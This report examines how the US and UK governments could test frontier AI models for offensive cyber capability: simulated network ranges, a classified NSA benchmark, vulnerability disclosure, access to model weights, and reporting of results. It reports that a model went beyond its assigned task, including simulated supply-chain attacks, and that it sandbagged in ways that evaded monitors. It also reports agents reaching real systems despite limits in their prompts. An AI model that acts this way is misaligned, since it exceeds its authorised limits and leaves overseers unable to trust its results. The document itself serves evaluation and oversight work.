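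Counting the steps a model completes gets more information out of each run. The April version of Mythos Preview averaged 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. It also matters where a model fails. The April version couldn't finish AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, which imitates an industrial site, but it got stuck in the ordinary office computers, so the result was little evidence of whether it could attack industrial equipment. The newer version finished that range in 3 of 10 attempts.

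Tests on a simulated network can also show whether a model takes actions nobody asked for, which a benchmark that only measures hacking skill would miss. In AISI's September 2026 tests, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra went outside its assigned task in a minority of cases, even when the instructions explicitly stated the limits, according to Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*. Its actions included simulated supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people will install.

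### What the agencies can add

The best-documented case of agency help is Zero Energy, a much harder range that AISI spent five months building. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the NCSC helped review the network's security design and that SpecterOps, an American security company, helped build the range. The range imitates a company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI didn't deliberately include a way in, so a model had to find its own.

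That makes an outside review of the design unusually important. If the builders had accidentally left an easy route open, a successful attack would have shown only that the network was badly built. Even with the review, a misconfigured router let the models reach internal systems without first breaking into the outer ones. A design review won't necessarily catch errors in how the equipment is set up, so the NCSC could usefully inspect the finished range as well. AISI plans to strengthen the isolation between parts of the network and to test models from two starting points, one outside the network and one inside.

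AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 runs it completed, and an infrastructure fault cut short the twelfth. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Twelve runs are enough to show a difference this large, because the confidence interval for a success rate of 12 out of 12 is 76–100%.

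This network also had no security team, though its computers had automated protection. AISI had turned off one of Windows' protective features because it didn't work well in the simulation, and OpenAI's safeguards were off too. From the range alone, AISI could conclude that the models broke into this network, but not how many real companies faced the same danger.

The NCSC could say more about the result because it sees real networks. Its deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of British company networks by themselves, given the security practices the NCSC commonly encounters. He warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* reports his view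 that the simulated network may be more secure than many live ones.

Agencies that study intruders could also help AISI decide which mistakes should end a run. In The Last Ones, models faced no penalty for actions that would set off an alarm. A real intruder who sets one off may lose months of work. An attack that succeeds but sets off an alarm could therefore be worthless to a spy, but still useful to a criminal who only wants to lock files and demand a ransom. GCHQ and the NSA know how much speed skilled hackers give up to stay hidden, and could help write rules for each kind of attacker.

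Incident reports can help evaluators choose which attacks to imitate next. The NCSC received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. Some of the rise may come from victims looking harder for signs of AI, which is another reason for evaluators to see the reports themselves and not just the count. In the United States, CISA publishes a catalogue of software flaws that attackers are known to have used. CAISI can use the catalogue on its own, but needs CISA's help to learn how the attackers combined the flaws. Agencies could also supply evidence about defence. *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes a joint centre, already run by the NCSC and AISI's parent department, that is exploring the use of frontier models to protect government systems.

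The hardest question to answer outside an intelligence agency is whether a model would let a capable state do something it could not already do. *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (NCSC, 2026) concludes that AI is unlikely to fundamentally change what hostile actors want, but highly likely to increase their speed, scale and efficiency. GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run on Zero Energy took 15.4 hours and cost $168. An experienced state team might manage the same attack without help, but a thousand attempts at that price would cost $168,000, and few states could hire enough people to do the same by hand. The NSA or GCHQ could tell an evaluator whether a shortage of skilled labour limits foreign hackers, or whether they already have more access than they can use.

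American examples of such help are scarce. The NSA belongs to TRAINS and takes part in the new voluntary programme, but there seems to be no public account of what it contributed to any particular test.

### Building a classified benchmark

The NSA's benchmark under the June order is secret, but private evaluators have published enough about their own benchmarks to show what building one involves. The most useful comparison is FrontierCyber, from the AI security company Irregular. Help Net Security's *Scoring AI hackers when there is no answer key* (2026) describes FrontierCyber in detail.

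The people building a test first have to choose its tasks. Irregular uses real phones, databases, online services and networks with their normal defences, without planting flaws in them. The NSA could choose targets the same way, but favour the systems that foreign hackers attack. The products could be unclassified even if the reasons for choosing them were secret.

Evaluators have to estimate how hard each task is, which is difficult when nobody knows whether a solution exists. Irregular sorts its tasks into four bands, from Easy to Elite, based on how much of the code the model can see, how many people have already searched it for flaws, how many steps an attack needs, and how strong the defences are. After the runs, it checks these estimates against the models' performance. The NSA could time its specialists on some of the tasks, which would provide a comparison between models and state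 hackers that no private company has.

Scoring has to credit partial success. Irregular plants markers that a model could see only by getting past a particular defence. For example, Irregular installs an oddly named app on a phone. If the name appears in the reasoning of a model that should only have access to the browser, the model has probably escaped the browser's limits. Automated checks confirm complete successes, human experts judge the doubtful cases, and a model scores the transcripts using examples that experts have already graded.

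Next, the builders must set how much computing each model may use. The models AISI tested were still improving at the maximum of 100 million tokens (a token is a word or part of one), so a model that falls below the threshold on a small budget could exceed it on a larger one. The NSA should probably choose a budget that a serious attacker could afford, which may be far more than a civilian evaluator would normally spend.

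The threshold has to allow for luck. Suppose the NSA designated any model that completed at least half of its runs on one decisive range.

| Runs | Chance of designating a model that truly succeeds 30% of the time | Chance of missing a model that truly succeeds 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15% | 17% |
| 40 | 0.6% | 7% |

Forty runs at GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost would come to only about $6,700. But running them one after another would take almost 26 days, so the NSA would need several copies of the range to leave enough time for analysis within a 30-day access period.

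Running a test more times won't help if the model is deliberately underperforming. Futurum Group notes that in adversarial testing, GPT-6 Astra could do this in ways that escaped even monitors built to catch it. Testers should therefore look for odd patterns, such as a model solving hard tasks but failing easier ones that need the same skill, and rerun those tasks with different instructions before accepting a low score.

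### Keeping it current

A benchmark like this goes out of date quickly. In July, Constantin (2026) reported in *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests* that models were becoming too capable for the existing cyber tests just as the American deadline for new ones approached. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. According to *Path to Astra*, OpenAI worried that the model had seen the answers in training, so it built another version of the test from 20 flaws disclosed between June and August. Astra still did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol on that version, so memorization probably wasn't the main reason for its score.

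The difficulty of the NSA's tasks can change even if they never leak, because software companies issue updates and someone may publish a flaw that models were meant to find. Irregular records the exact software versions, settings and scoring rules for each evaluation, and compares scores only when all of these match. When the NSA replaces tasks, it should run a few older models on both the old and new sets to see whether the new one is harder. It also needs some tasks that no current model can do. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found large gains in the three lower bands but no success on an Elite task, which leaves room to measure improvement in the next model.

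Zero Energy took five months to build and FrontierCyber took six, so the NSA would have to start on a replacement almost as soon as each version was ready. Secrecy slows this work unless uncleared CAISI engineers maintain the software and the NSA handles the choice of tasks, the baselines and the threshold.

The results also stay useful for only a short time. The AI Security Institute estimates that open-weight models are four to seven months behind the frontier in cyber, down from six to ten months. Within about half a year of the NSA designating a company's model, anyone may be able to download a similar one, which the voluntary programme wouldn't test.

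### What a secret threshold costs developers

The NSA has good reasons to hide the tasks, but weaker reasons to hide the threshold. Hiding the threshold mainly stops a company from making its model score just below it, which the company could do only if it could also reproduce the test.

The law firm Ropes & Gray points out that developers who don't know the criteria may not know in advance whether a model qualifies for designation, and that the public gets no chance to comment on the criteria, though it normally would for a federal standard. A developer therefore can't tell whether to plan for a month of government access. It also can't tell which ability caused the designation, which it would need to know to strengthen the right safeguard. Foreign developers may also face objections at home if they submit models to an American intelligence agency for a secret evaluation.

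In *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues advise companies to assess their models' cyber capabilities themselves and to consider getting security clearances for some staff. This is reasonable advice for OpenAI or Google, which can afford to follow it, but a start-up with one promising model and no cleared employees would have to wait for the government's assessment.

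The NSA could keep its tasks secret but publish a description of the threshold, such as the ability to break into a well-defended company network without human help. OpenAI does something similar with its own "Critical" level for cyber. CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”* reports that AISI considered the Zero Energy results to support OpenAI's judgement that both Astra models meet that level. The NSA could also release old tasks once they no longer distinguish between models. Neither step would need a new order, because the June order already allows the agencies to share assessments with developers "as appropriate".

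### Flaws an agency would rather keep

An agency that breaks into foreign networks may rely on software flaws unknown to the software's maker. If GCHQ knows of such a flaw and a model finds the same one during an AISI test, AISI will want to tell the maker, whose fix could shut GCHQ out of a foreign network. GCHQ might be tempted to steer AISI away from that software, but even suggesting this would hint that it knows of a flaw there. This conflict and the agency's own interest in using the models give it reasons to be less helpful than it could be, even if it would never sabotage a test.

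The United States decides what to do with such flaws through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. Its most recent public charter appears to date from November 2017. Under it, an agency that learns of a flaw that isn't publicly known submits it to a secretariat at the NSA and recommends either disclosing it or keeping it secret. The secretariat alerts the other agencies, and those with an interest have five working days to agree or object. If any object, the agencies' specialists try to reach a compromise. If they can't, a review board votes, and an agency that loses can appeal within the White House.

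The board weighs a flaw's value for intelligence, law enforcement or military operations against how many people use the software, how much damage an attacker could do and how likely others are to find the flaw. It also considers the effect on American companies and on relations with allies. Each year, it must reconsider the flaws it has kept secret. The charter favours disclosure in most cases, but agreements with foreign partners or private suppliers can limit what the government may reveal. According to a report by the Director of National Intelligence's office, the government disclosed 39 flaws in 2023, ten of them after first deciding to keep them secret. The government didn't say how many others it kept secret.

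CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which has a seat on the board. CAISI could ask the department to argue for disclosure, or at least to explain to the board what current models can find.

Britain's Equities Process, which GCHQ described publicly in 2018, also favours disclosure by default. A panel of technical experts from the intelligence agencies, including the NCSC, first considers each flaw. If they can't agree, the case goes to a GCHQ board whose chair usually comes from the NCSC, and the hardest cases can reach GCHQ's director or the Foreign Secretary. GCHQ reviews its decisions to keep flaws at least once a year, and the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, a senior judge, oversees the process. The NCSC's staff, who work on defence, have a lot of influence over these decisions, but they belong to the same organisation as the people who want to use the flaws.

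AI should make both governments more willing to disclose flaws, because the better models get at finding them, the more likely a rival is to find one that an agency is keeping secret. But these processes may not be able to handle the number of flaws that models could find. Astra found two unknown flaws while OpenAI was testing it on 20 known ones, and OpenAI said it was disclosing both. If a series of government tests revealed hundreds, a committee of busy officials couldn't consider each one carefully.

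CAISI and the agencies should therefore agree before a test begins on how to handle any new flaws it uncovers. The simplest rule would be to report each flaw to the software's maker by a fixed date and bar the agencies from using it in the meantime. AI developers have reason to insist on this, since few would want a safety test of their model to supply the NSA with hacking tools. The reports could go through a clearinghouse that the June order told the Treasury to set up in consultation with officials including the NSA's director. Its role is to check newly discovered flaws and coordinate repairs.

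An agency can avoid some of the conflict by lending specialists from its defensive side, as Britain does with the NCSC. It can also offer security flaws it has already decided to disclose. These are unlikely to be in any model's training data, so they would make excellent test questions for the few weeks before the vendor publishes a fix. The test would have to run on isolated computers.

### Sharing threat information with companies

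The company that suffered a real AI-assisted attack, or the developer whose model the attacker used, may have the best record of it. In the United States, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 is the main law on sharing such records. It lets companies share technical signs of an attack, called cyber threat indicators, with each other and the government. If they follow its rules, which include removing personal details unrelated to the threat, it protects them from lawsuits over the sharing. It also gives them some protection under antitrust law and exempts the records from public-information requests.

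Companies can't count on the Act staying in force. It expired on 30 September 2025, and Congress revived it that November, but only until the end of January 2026. Congress then extended it to 30 September 2026. Companies should check that it is still in force before they rely on it. Sharing isn't necessarily illegal without the Act, but a cautious company lawyer has much more reason to refuse.

Even with the Act in force, a company generally has to send its indicators through the Homeland Security Department's system to get full protection. That department then passes them to several others, including Commerce. A developer that emailed an attack log straight to CAISI might not be protected. The Act covers signs of threats and weaknesses, which probably include a log of criminals using a model against a bank but not a model's score on a practice range. Ropes & Gray similarly advises members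 of the new clearinghouse to check that what they share falls within the Act and to remember that a court could later demand the data.

Britain has no close equivalent. Companies mostly report to the NCSC voluntarily and in confidence. The planned Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would require providers of essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours. Ministers should say whether the NCSC may pass those reports to AISI for designing tests. Freedom-of-information law fully exempts material from GCHQ, of which the NCSC is part, so companies may find it safer to let the NCSC forward a report than to send it to AISI directly.

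### Isolating a shared test site

AI agents reached real systems during misconfigured tests in 2026, so a site that evaluators and agencies share must have no route from the simulated network to the internet or to any agency's computers. Instructions in the prompt aren't enough to prevent this. In one evaluation, AISI allowed internet access so that agents could download tools, as a human attacker would. The prompt listed the networks the agents could attack and several systems they could not. OpenAI nevertheless reports 19 incidents, two involving GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest involving another company's models.

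Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that AISI ran the Zero Energy tests with the internet off and monitored the models' actions separately. A shared site should do the same and load the necessary tools beforehand. The agents should not be able to reach the monitoring system, and one person on duty should have the authority to stop a run without asking either organisation. Staff should check logs before removing them, and rebuild the network from a clean copy after each run.

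The router error in Zero Energy did no harm outside the range, but a similar mistake at the outer boundary could. The AI Security Institute has already used frontier models to find misconfigurations in its own cloud systems, and could try using them to check a test site before each new evaluation. In any case, the agencies' classified files should stay on separate machines with no network connection to the test site, because a model that can break into a hardened company network in 15 hours might also be able to reach them.

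## Testing a company's unreleased model inside government

Evaluators and agencies can build a secure test site together, but they still have to persuade a company to bring its most valuable product there. Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing, so the company can refuse to take part or set conditions. It has its own secrets to protect, and it knows that one of the agencies asking for the model would also like to use it.

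### CAISI's agreements with developers

CAISI signed its first agreements in August 2024, when it was still the US AI Safety Institute. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* describes memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave the institute access to major new models before and after release. The institute planned to work closely with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to both companies.

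In May 2026 Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements too. CAISI said it had also renegotiated its earlier partnerships to fit the Commerce Secretary's directives and the AI Action Plan. The new agreements cover tests before release, assessments afterwards and joint research. They are also meant to help the government understand "the state of international AI competition", a purpose missing from the 2024 announcement. A company might reasonably ask who else in government will read its results for that purpose.

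Developers often give CAISI a version of their model with weakened safeguards. Ideally they would also supply the finished version, so that CAISI can test how hard its safeguards are to bypass.

CAISI's count of more than 40 evaluations is hard to interpret because it didn't say how many of the models were unreleased, how often other agencies took part, or whether any test ran on a classified network. The agreements "support" classified testing, which may mean only that they allow it. They also let evaluators from across government participate, so a company that signed with the Commerce Department could have its model tested by an NSA analyst. The contract should list the agencies that may take part and let the company object to any addition.

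The White House reportedly had the May announcement taken down. According to Axios' *AI+ Government*, CAISI got the instruction shortly after publishing it, while the White House was working out the June order. The Wall Street Journal's account in the Hindustan Times agrees. Both rely on anonymous sources, possibly the same ones, and neither says that anyone cancelled the agreements. If the reports are right, the three companies that had just signed with CAISI learned that the White House could make it withdraw its own press release.

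### The unpublished terms of August 2026

CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that the White House finished the order's voluntary framework by the beginning of August but kept it confidential. Companies don't have to say whether they took part. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had submitted its Astra model and called the process "productive".

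Most of what outsiders know about how the government would handle models comes from Axios' *Scoop* (2026), which relies on people briefed at the White House. The government would store models in high-security environments and keep detailed logs of who uses them. Officials from several offices would take part in the review. Officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible, which makes the results more relevant to the product but leaves less time to fix problems.

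Axios also reported that "employees would be limited from accessing models" during the review. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, takes this to mean the company's own employees. That would disrupt work at a developer whose engineers use the new model every day, though it would also reduce the risk of accidents with a model that is still being tested. The phrase could equally refer to government employees, which would fit the order's call for protection against insider risk. A developer needs to know which meaning is intended before it agrees, but only a handful of companies were present when officials explained the terms.

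### Three ways to connect the model and the secret

If the NNSA wants to ask a company's unreleased model a classified question, the question and the model have to be on the same computer, and whoever controls that computer may be able to see both.

With remote access, testers at a secure government site send prompts to the model on the company's servers. The company keeps the weights and can cut off access at any time. But its servers must decrypt each prompt before the model can process it, so the staff who run them could in principle read it. The company can promise to switch off its logs, but the agency would struggle to check that it had. Testers therefore have to stick to unclassified prompts unless the government has approved those servers for classified material. Even unclassified prompts can reveal what the agency is worried about, for example if two hundred of them ask about one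 obscure laboratory step, so testers should mix in unrelated questions.

Running the model on a classified network hides the prompts from the company, so this is the best choice for the most sensitive nuclear and cyber tests. The company gives the government an encrypted copy of the weights, and engineers install it on computers with no outside connection. The danger for the company is that someone could steal the weights and run the model without the company's monitoring or its power to block users. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte and fits on a pocket-sized drive. The site can reduce the risk of theft by requiring two people to unlock the storage, disabling ports for portable drives, and keeping the decryption key in separate hardware.

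Installation errors can also affect the results. Developers tune their software for their own chips, and a badly installed copy may perform worse than the original. Testers can catch this by comparing the two copies' scores on some unclassified questions. They should also record a cryptographic hash of the weights, a short code that changes if the file does, so that the company can later confirm whether it released the same version.

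The third method is to give the questions to the developer's own cleared staff. They know how to get the best performance from the model, and the weights stay with the company, but the room and computer they use need government approval too. The bigger problem is that people paid by the developer would know the test. They might warn a colleague or remember the questions while working on the next model, and an agency couldn't easily prove either. The agency could reduce this risk by sending an observer and retiring the questions afterwards. Developers without cleared staff can't use this method.

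| Method | Who can see the prompts | Who holds the weights | What could leak to the company | What could leak from the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote access | Government testers and, potentially, the company's server staff | Company | Questions, and the agency's interests | Answers and weaknesses of the model |
| Copy on a classified network | Cleared government testers | Company and government | Very little, apart from what the findings reveal | The weights themselves, as well as answers and weaknesses |
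| Developer's cleared staff | Those staff and the agency | Company | Questions and perhaps the marking key | Results and anything an observer sees |

CAISI is also looking for a way to test models without either side revealing its secrets to the other. NIST's *Announcement* reports a research agreement with OpenMined, a non-profit that develops software for secure computation between organisations. One technique uses a protected area of a chip that runs only software both sides have approved. The company would send in encrypted weights and the agency encrypted questions, and only the results they had agreed to release would come out. Both would still have to trust the chip's maker and the software, and a security agency might take years to approve the method for classified questions.

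For now, remote access is enough for unclassified tests, so agencies should ask for a copy of a model's weights only when the model needs a classified test. Government buildings would then hold fewer sets of weights. Cleared company staff are most useful advising on installation, which they can do without seeing the test questions.

### Legal protection for company secrets

The Trade Secrets Act (18 U.S.C. 1905) makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose a company's trade secrets or confidential business information unless another law authorises the disclosure. A convicted employee loses their job and can be imprisoned for up to a year. But the Act generally doesn't let the company sue the person who leaked, and it doesn't cover most contractors, so it may not apply to a national-laboratory scientist employed by the laboratory's operator. Everyone who handles the model should therefore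 sign a separate non-disclosure agreement that the company can enforce.

Freedom-of-information law could also expose what a developer shares with an agency. Agencies must disclose requested records unless a specific exemption applies or the law prohibits disclosure (Protect Democracy, *Combined FOIA Requests*, 2026). Exemption 4 protects trade secrets and confidential commercial information obtained from outside the government. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court held that information counts as confidential at least when its owner normally keeps it private and the government has promised to do the same. A developer should get that promise in writing.

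The exemption fits the weights and the company's documents well, but CAISI's own test results less well, because a score that CAISI produced isn't obviously something it "obtained" from the company. Classification would protect some results, and the exemption for internal deliberations might protect drafts. A cooperative research and development agreement, the kind of contract CAISI has with OpenMined, may be a better solution. By law, a federal laboratory can protect commercially sensitive results of research under such an agreement for up to five years, even if its own staff produced them. The 2024 deals with Anthropic and OpenAI were memoranda of understanding, and it's unclear what legal form the 2026 deals take.

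No contract can remove every risk to the company. The exemptions don't allow an agency to withhold records from Congress, and a non-disclosure agreement can't stop federal employees from reporting wrongdoing to an inspector general. If the weights leaked, the company would find it very hard to put a price on the loss.

The company also has little protection against the review's outcome. The law firm Wilson Sonsini points out that a developer has limited ability to challenge a designation based on a classified record. The order sets no deadline for the government's reply. Wilson Sonsini also considers a designated model a strong candidate for export controls, so a company could volunteer for a safety test and then lose foreign customers because of the result.

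### Limits on the agencies' own use

An NSA team testing an unreleased model without safeguards could use it against a foreign network. No public evidence shows that the NSA has used test access this way, and it can buy commercial models for its operations. But a test version may be more useful for hacking than anything on sale, because the developer has removed the refusals and no rival intelligence service has it yet. The temptation to use it this way would be greatest in the month before release.

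Other kinds of reuse would be harder to notice. The agency could keep its copy of the model, train its own systems on the model's answers, or find a way past the safeguards and not report it, so it could use the same method on the public version.

The White House order calls for "appropriate" requirements on how the government may use a model, but it doesn't say what they are. It also states that it creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government. A developer therefore needs its own contract, which should:

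- allow only listed tests, on simulated systems
- ban training other models on the answers
- require the company's consent before another agency or a foreign government gets access
- require testers to report any method of defeating the safeguards
- set a date for deleting the weights, with a named official who certifies it.

If the NSA wants the model for operations, it should negotiate a separate contract, preferably through different staff. Otherwise the company may worry that refusing the sale would hurt its chances in the review.

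Written limits have some legal force, although the company's strongest sanction is to withhold its next model. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a case about pesticide data, the Supreme Court held that the government may owe compensation if it uses a company's trade secrets after explicitly promising not to. A breach would be hard to prove, especially if the agency has a classified copy of the model, because the company couldn't see how it was used and the government could invoke the state-secrets privilege to keep evidence out of court. Remote access would at least let the company see when and how much the agency uses the model. For a classified copy, an inspector general or a cleared CAISI official could check the access logs and tell the company only whether the agency kept to the contract. This is weaker than letting the company check for itself, but it's probably the most an intelligence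 agency would accept.

### Pressure on companies to take part

Companies may find it hard to withhold a model, even though the framework is described as voluntary. De Mooy reports in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026) that the eight weeks in which officials developed the framework included a nineteen-day shutdown of Anthropic's frontier models under an export-control order. She thinks developers have probably calculated that resisting would be worse for them than complying. A source quoted in Axios's *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) said the framework depends on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces".

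Anthropic apparently kept sharing its models despite this treatment. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reports that it gave American bodies, but not AISI, early access to Mythos 5.1, which came out on 1 September. Anthropic said that no organisation outside the United States had the model. Later that month, the White House reportedly asked both Anthropic and OpenAI to keep new models from AISI until American officials had tested them.

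The most visible loss of cooperation was in Britain, although it isn't clear that the dispute caused it. British officials saw a wider protectionist shift among American companies. In October the administration reversed its request, according to a Telegraph report relayed by The Straits Times in *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* quotes the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirming that AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He also warned that a country reliant on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) noted that it was still unclear in mid-October whether the American framework itself restricts sharing with foreign governments.

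Pressure can make a company deliver a model, but testers also need things the company can easily hold back, such as a version without safeguards, its own worrying test results, and advice on getting the best performance. A developer that fears a bad result will shut down its product has good reason to supply the minimum. Nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether it has done so. Officials could reduce this incentive by promising in writing not to restrict a model solely on the basis of voluntary test results, and to give the company a chance to fix the problem first.

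### A 30-day timetable for one model

The durations in the following timetable are invented for illustration. The timetable assumes that the NSA has already designated the model as covered and that the contract, secure computers and cleared testers are ready. The first assumption is optimistic, because the order seems to offer the 30 days only for covered models, but the NSA presumably needs some access to decide whether a model is covered.

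| Days | Step | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Access | The company opens remote access and delivers encrypted weights |
| 3–8 | Secure installation | Engineers install and check the copy while CAISI runs unclassified tests remotely |
| 9–18 | Tests in three threat areas | Cyber tests take ten days, nuclear and radiological tests eight, and chemical and biological tests seven, all at the same time |
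| 19–22 | Marking | Specialists mark the answers and investigate odd results |
| 23–26 | Review for release | Classification officials decide what the company may read |
| 27–28 | Findings to the developer | CAISI and the agencies explain the results and suggest changes |
| 29–30 | Spare | |

Everything except the classified tests takes 18 days. If a developer offered only two weeks, CAISI would have no time for the classified tests and would have to rely on remote testing.

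| What goes wrong | Day on which the developer has the findings |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 28 |
| The chemical and biological tests take three extra days | 28 |
| Installation takes three extra days | 31 |
| There is only one installed copy, and the teams take turns | 43 |
| One answer needs a classification decision that takes 30 days | 54 |

The chemical and biological tests can run late because the cyber tests take longer. Installation has only two days to spare. The company and the agencies could rehearse it with an older model, and if that cut installation from six days to two, the schedule would have six spare days instead of two.

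If the three teams have to share one copy, testing takes 25 days instead of ten. More computers would remove the delay, but putting copies of the weights at different sites would give thieves more places to steal them from. Running several copies at one site and bringing the testers there would be safer, provided the NNSA and the NSA can agree on who may enter.

The review for release can cause the longest delay. If an agency takes the full 30 days it has for a classification decision, one unexpected answer submitted on day 23 could hold up the findings until day 54. For each threat area, an official with the authority to classify information should therefore sit with the markers from day 19. The reviewers should also be able to hold back one doubtful answer and release everything else on time.

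Even if every step goes to plan, the company has only two days of the 30-day window left to respond to the classified results. CAISI should send its unclassified findings by day ten, so that the company can start strengthening its safeguards while the agencies are still testing. The window ends when the model goes to trusted partners, and the company may have more time for repairs before public release. The contract should specify whether the agencies can test the repaired version, because otherwise they may never learn whether the changes worked.

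## Reporting results and checking that the arrangement works

A security agency's help matters only if the findings reach someone who can act on them. Transformer reports that CAISI seems to have tested one of Anthropic's models days before export controls took it offline in the summer of 2026, but the results reportedly had little influence on the decision. Lawmakers from both parties later asked the Commerce Department for the technical evaluations behind the controls, according to a press release carried by Capitol Releases.

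### Who needs the findings

| Reader | What they have to decide | What they can have |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Which safeguards to strengthen, and whether to delay release | All unclassified results, plus a releasable account of any classified finding |
| Ministers or the White House | Whether to warn people, ask for a delay or restrict a model | Everything |
| Operators of critical infrastructure | What to repair first | The kinds of attack the model can carry out, and the defences that stopped it |
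| Legislature | Whether to change the law or the budget | The public version for all members, and the classified one for committees that handle secrets |
| Other researchers | Whether the method is sound | Methods, retired questions and some logs |
| Public | How far to trust the product and the government's checks | A short summary that admits what is missing |

Infrastructure operators are easy to overlook when results are reported. The June 2026 order gives "trusted partners" early access to covered models, but there are no published criteria for choosing them. In a memo for the Federation of American Scientists, Liu proposes that NIST consult the NSA and CISA and then publish criteria based on what an organisation does. A water company could then at least find out whether it might qualify. Most operators will never be partners, though, so they need warnings they can read without a clearance.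 AISI gave one in July, in a public report on open-weight models. It concluded that defenders have "a short window to prepare" before today's best AI hacking skills become available without the companies' safeguards (quoted in Clark 2026, *Import AI 465*).

Researchers need more than scores. Sayash Kapoor, who co-wrote a recent paper on evaluating AI agents, told the Associated Press that checking only an agent's final answer can miss a huge mistake it made along the way.

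### One report in three versions

In August 2026, five senators asked the administration how it decides to limit access to advanced models. They requested an unclassified reply, "with a classified annex if necessary", according to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*. Reports on model evaluations could use the same format, with a separate version for the developer.

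CAISI and the agencies should write all three versions together, from one numbered list of findings. The classified annex would contain everything, including which questions mattered and how the model's abilities compare with those of real attackers. The company's version would leave out anything that reveals the secret questions, but would still have to cover which ability caused concern, how confident the testers are and what they want changed. The public summary would name the model, the threat areas and the agencies that took part, and give the general result. Each shorter version should list the numbers of the findings it omits, so readers can see how much is missing. If an agency considers even that too revealing, the summary can at least include a note that it is incomplete.

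Suppose a model does moderately well on three hundred chemistry questions, but very well on the twelve that a weapons specialist has privately marked as important. The annex would identify the twelve. The developer would learn that its model is too helpful with troubleshooting, and that CAISI will retest it in two weeks. The public would learn that testers had found a serious concern about chemical weapons, that the developer was changing its safeguards, and that some of the evidence was classified. The public summary shouldn't describe the model's performance as moderate, because that would mislead readers about the danger, even though it would be true of the unclassified test.

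CAISI should also publish on a fixed schedule, in the same format for every model. If it published summaries only for harmless models, people would soon infer that a model without a summary was dangerous.

Publishing exact scores can reveal a secret threshold. Suppose CAISI publishes a cyber score for every model, and the press learns which models the NSA has designated as covered. If the lowest designated model scored 82 and the highest undesignated one scored 79, outsiders would know roughly where the threshold was on CAISI's scale. CAISI could prevent this by publishing broad score bands, or by waiting a few months to publish the scores.

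### The halt to CAISI's reports

CAISI's earliest evaluation reports covered American models. In late 2024, it and its British counterpart published joint reports on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, each within weeks of the model's release.

Since 2025, CAISI's public evaluations have mostly covered Chinese models, although it still tests American ones privately. Publication was sometimes slow even before the White House intervened. A former State Department official wrote in Just Security that CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, but that the results weren't published for months because Commerce's leaders were indecisive. By spring 2026, the public work NIST listed included an evaluation of another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, and an agreement to support the testing of AI that federal agencies buy.

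In June, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and other officials told CAISI to stop publishing model assessments while the administration implemented the new executive order, according to the Wall Street Journal report in the Hindustan Times. CAISI continued to test models and work with other agencies internally.

The halt wasn't complete, as CAISI released its 21-page *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), on a Chinese open-weight model, on 17 July, nine days after finishing it. CAISI judged the model's cyber skills similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6. It also found that GLM-5.2's safeguards blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than those of the American models used for comparison.

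UK AISI and CAISI published their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* on 23 July 2026, a week after the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 and four days before the model was due to be available for anyone to download. On AISI's simulated company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average and completed the attack once in ten attempts, while the best American models averaged 28.5 steps. The report is a good example of a public summary because it also explains how the network was easier to attack than a real one.

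Both July reports used American models only for comparison. Officials may have exempted Chinese models from the halt or approved these two reports individually. There seems to be no public explanation.

The best-documented question from Congress came in a 13 August letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick from Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China. Khanna (2026) asked why the administration had blocked CAISI's assessments and removed its announcement of agreements with companies. He was mostly concerned about Chinese models, and cited reports that CAISI had stopped publishing results on their propaganda and censorship, although the administration's AI Action Plan had called for that work. He asked for answers by 1 September, but no reply appears to be public.

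In November the Associated Press reported that CAISI had stopped publishing its research, and that the White House hadn't responded to specific questions about it. The claim about publishing is a little too broad if it means all of CAISI's work, because NIST has issued guidance on preparing for incidents during AI training and testing under the centre's new name. But there appears to be no public model assessment since the one on Kimi K3, which the two bodies last updated on 12 August.

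### The arguments about the halt

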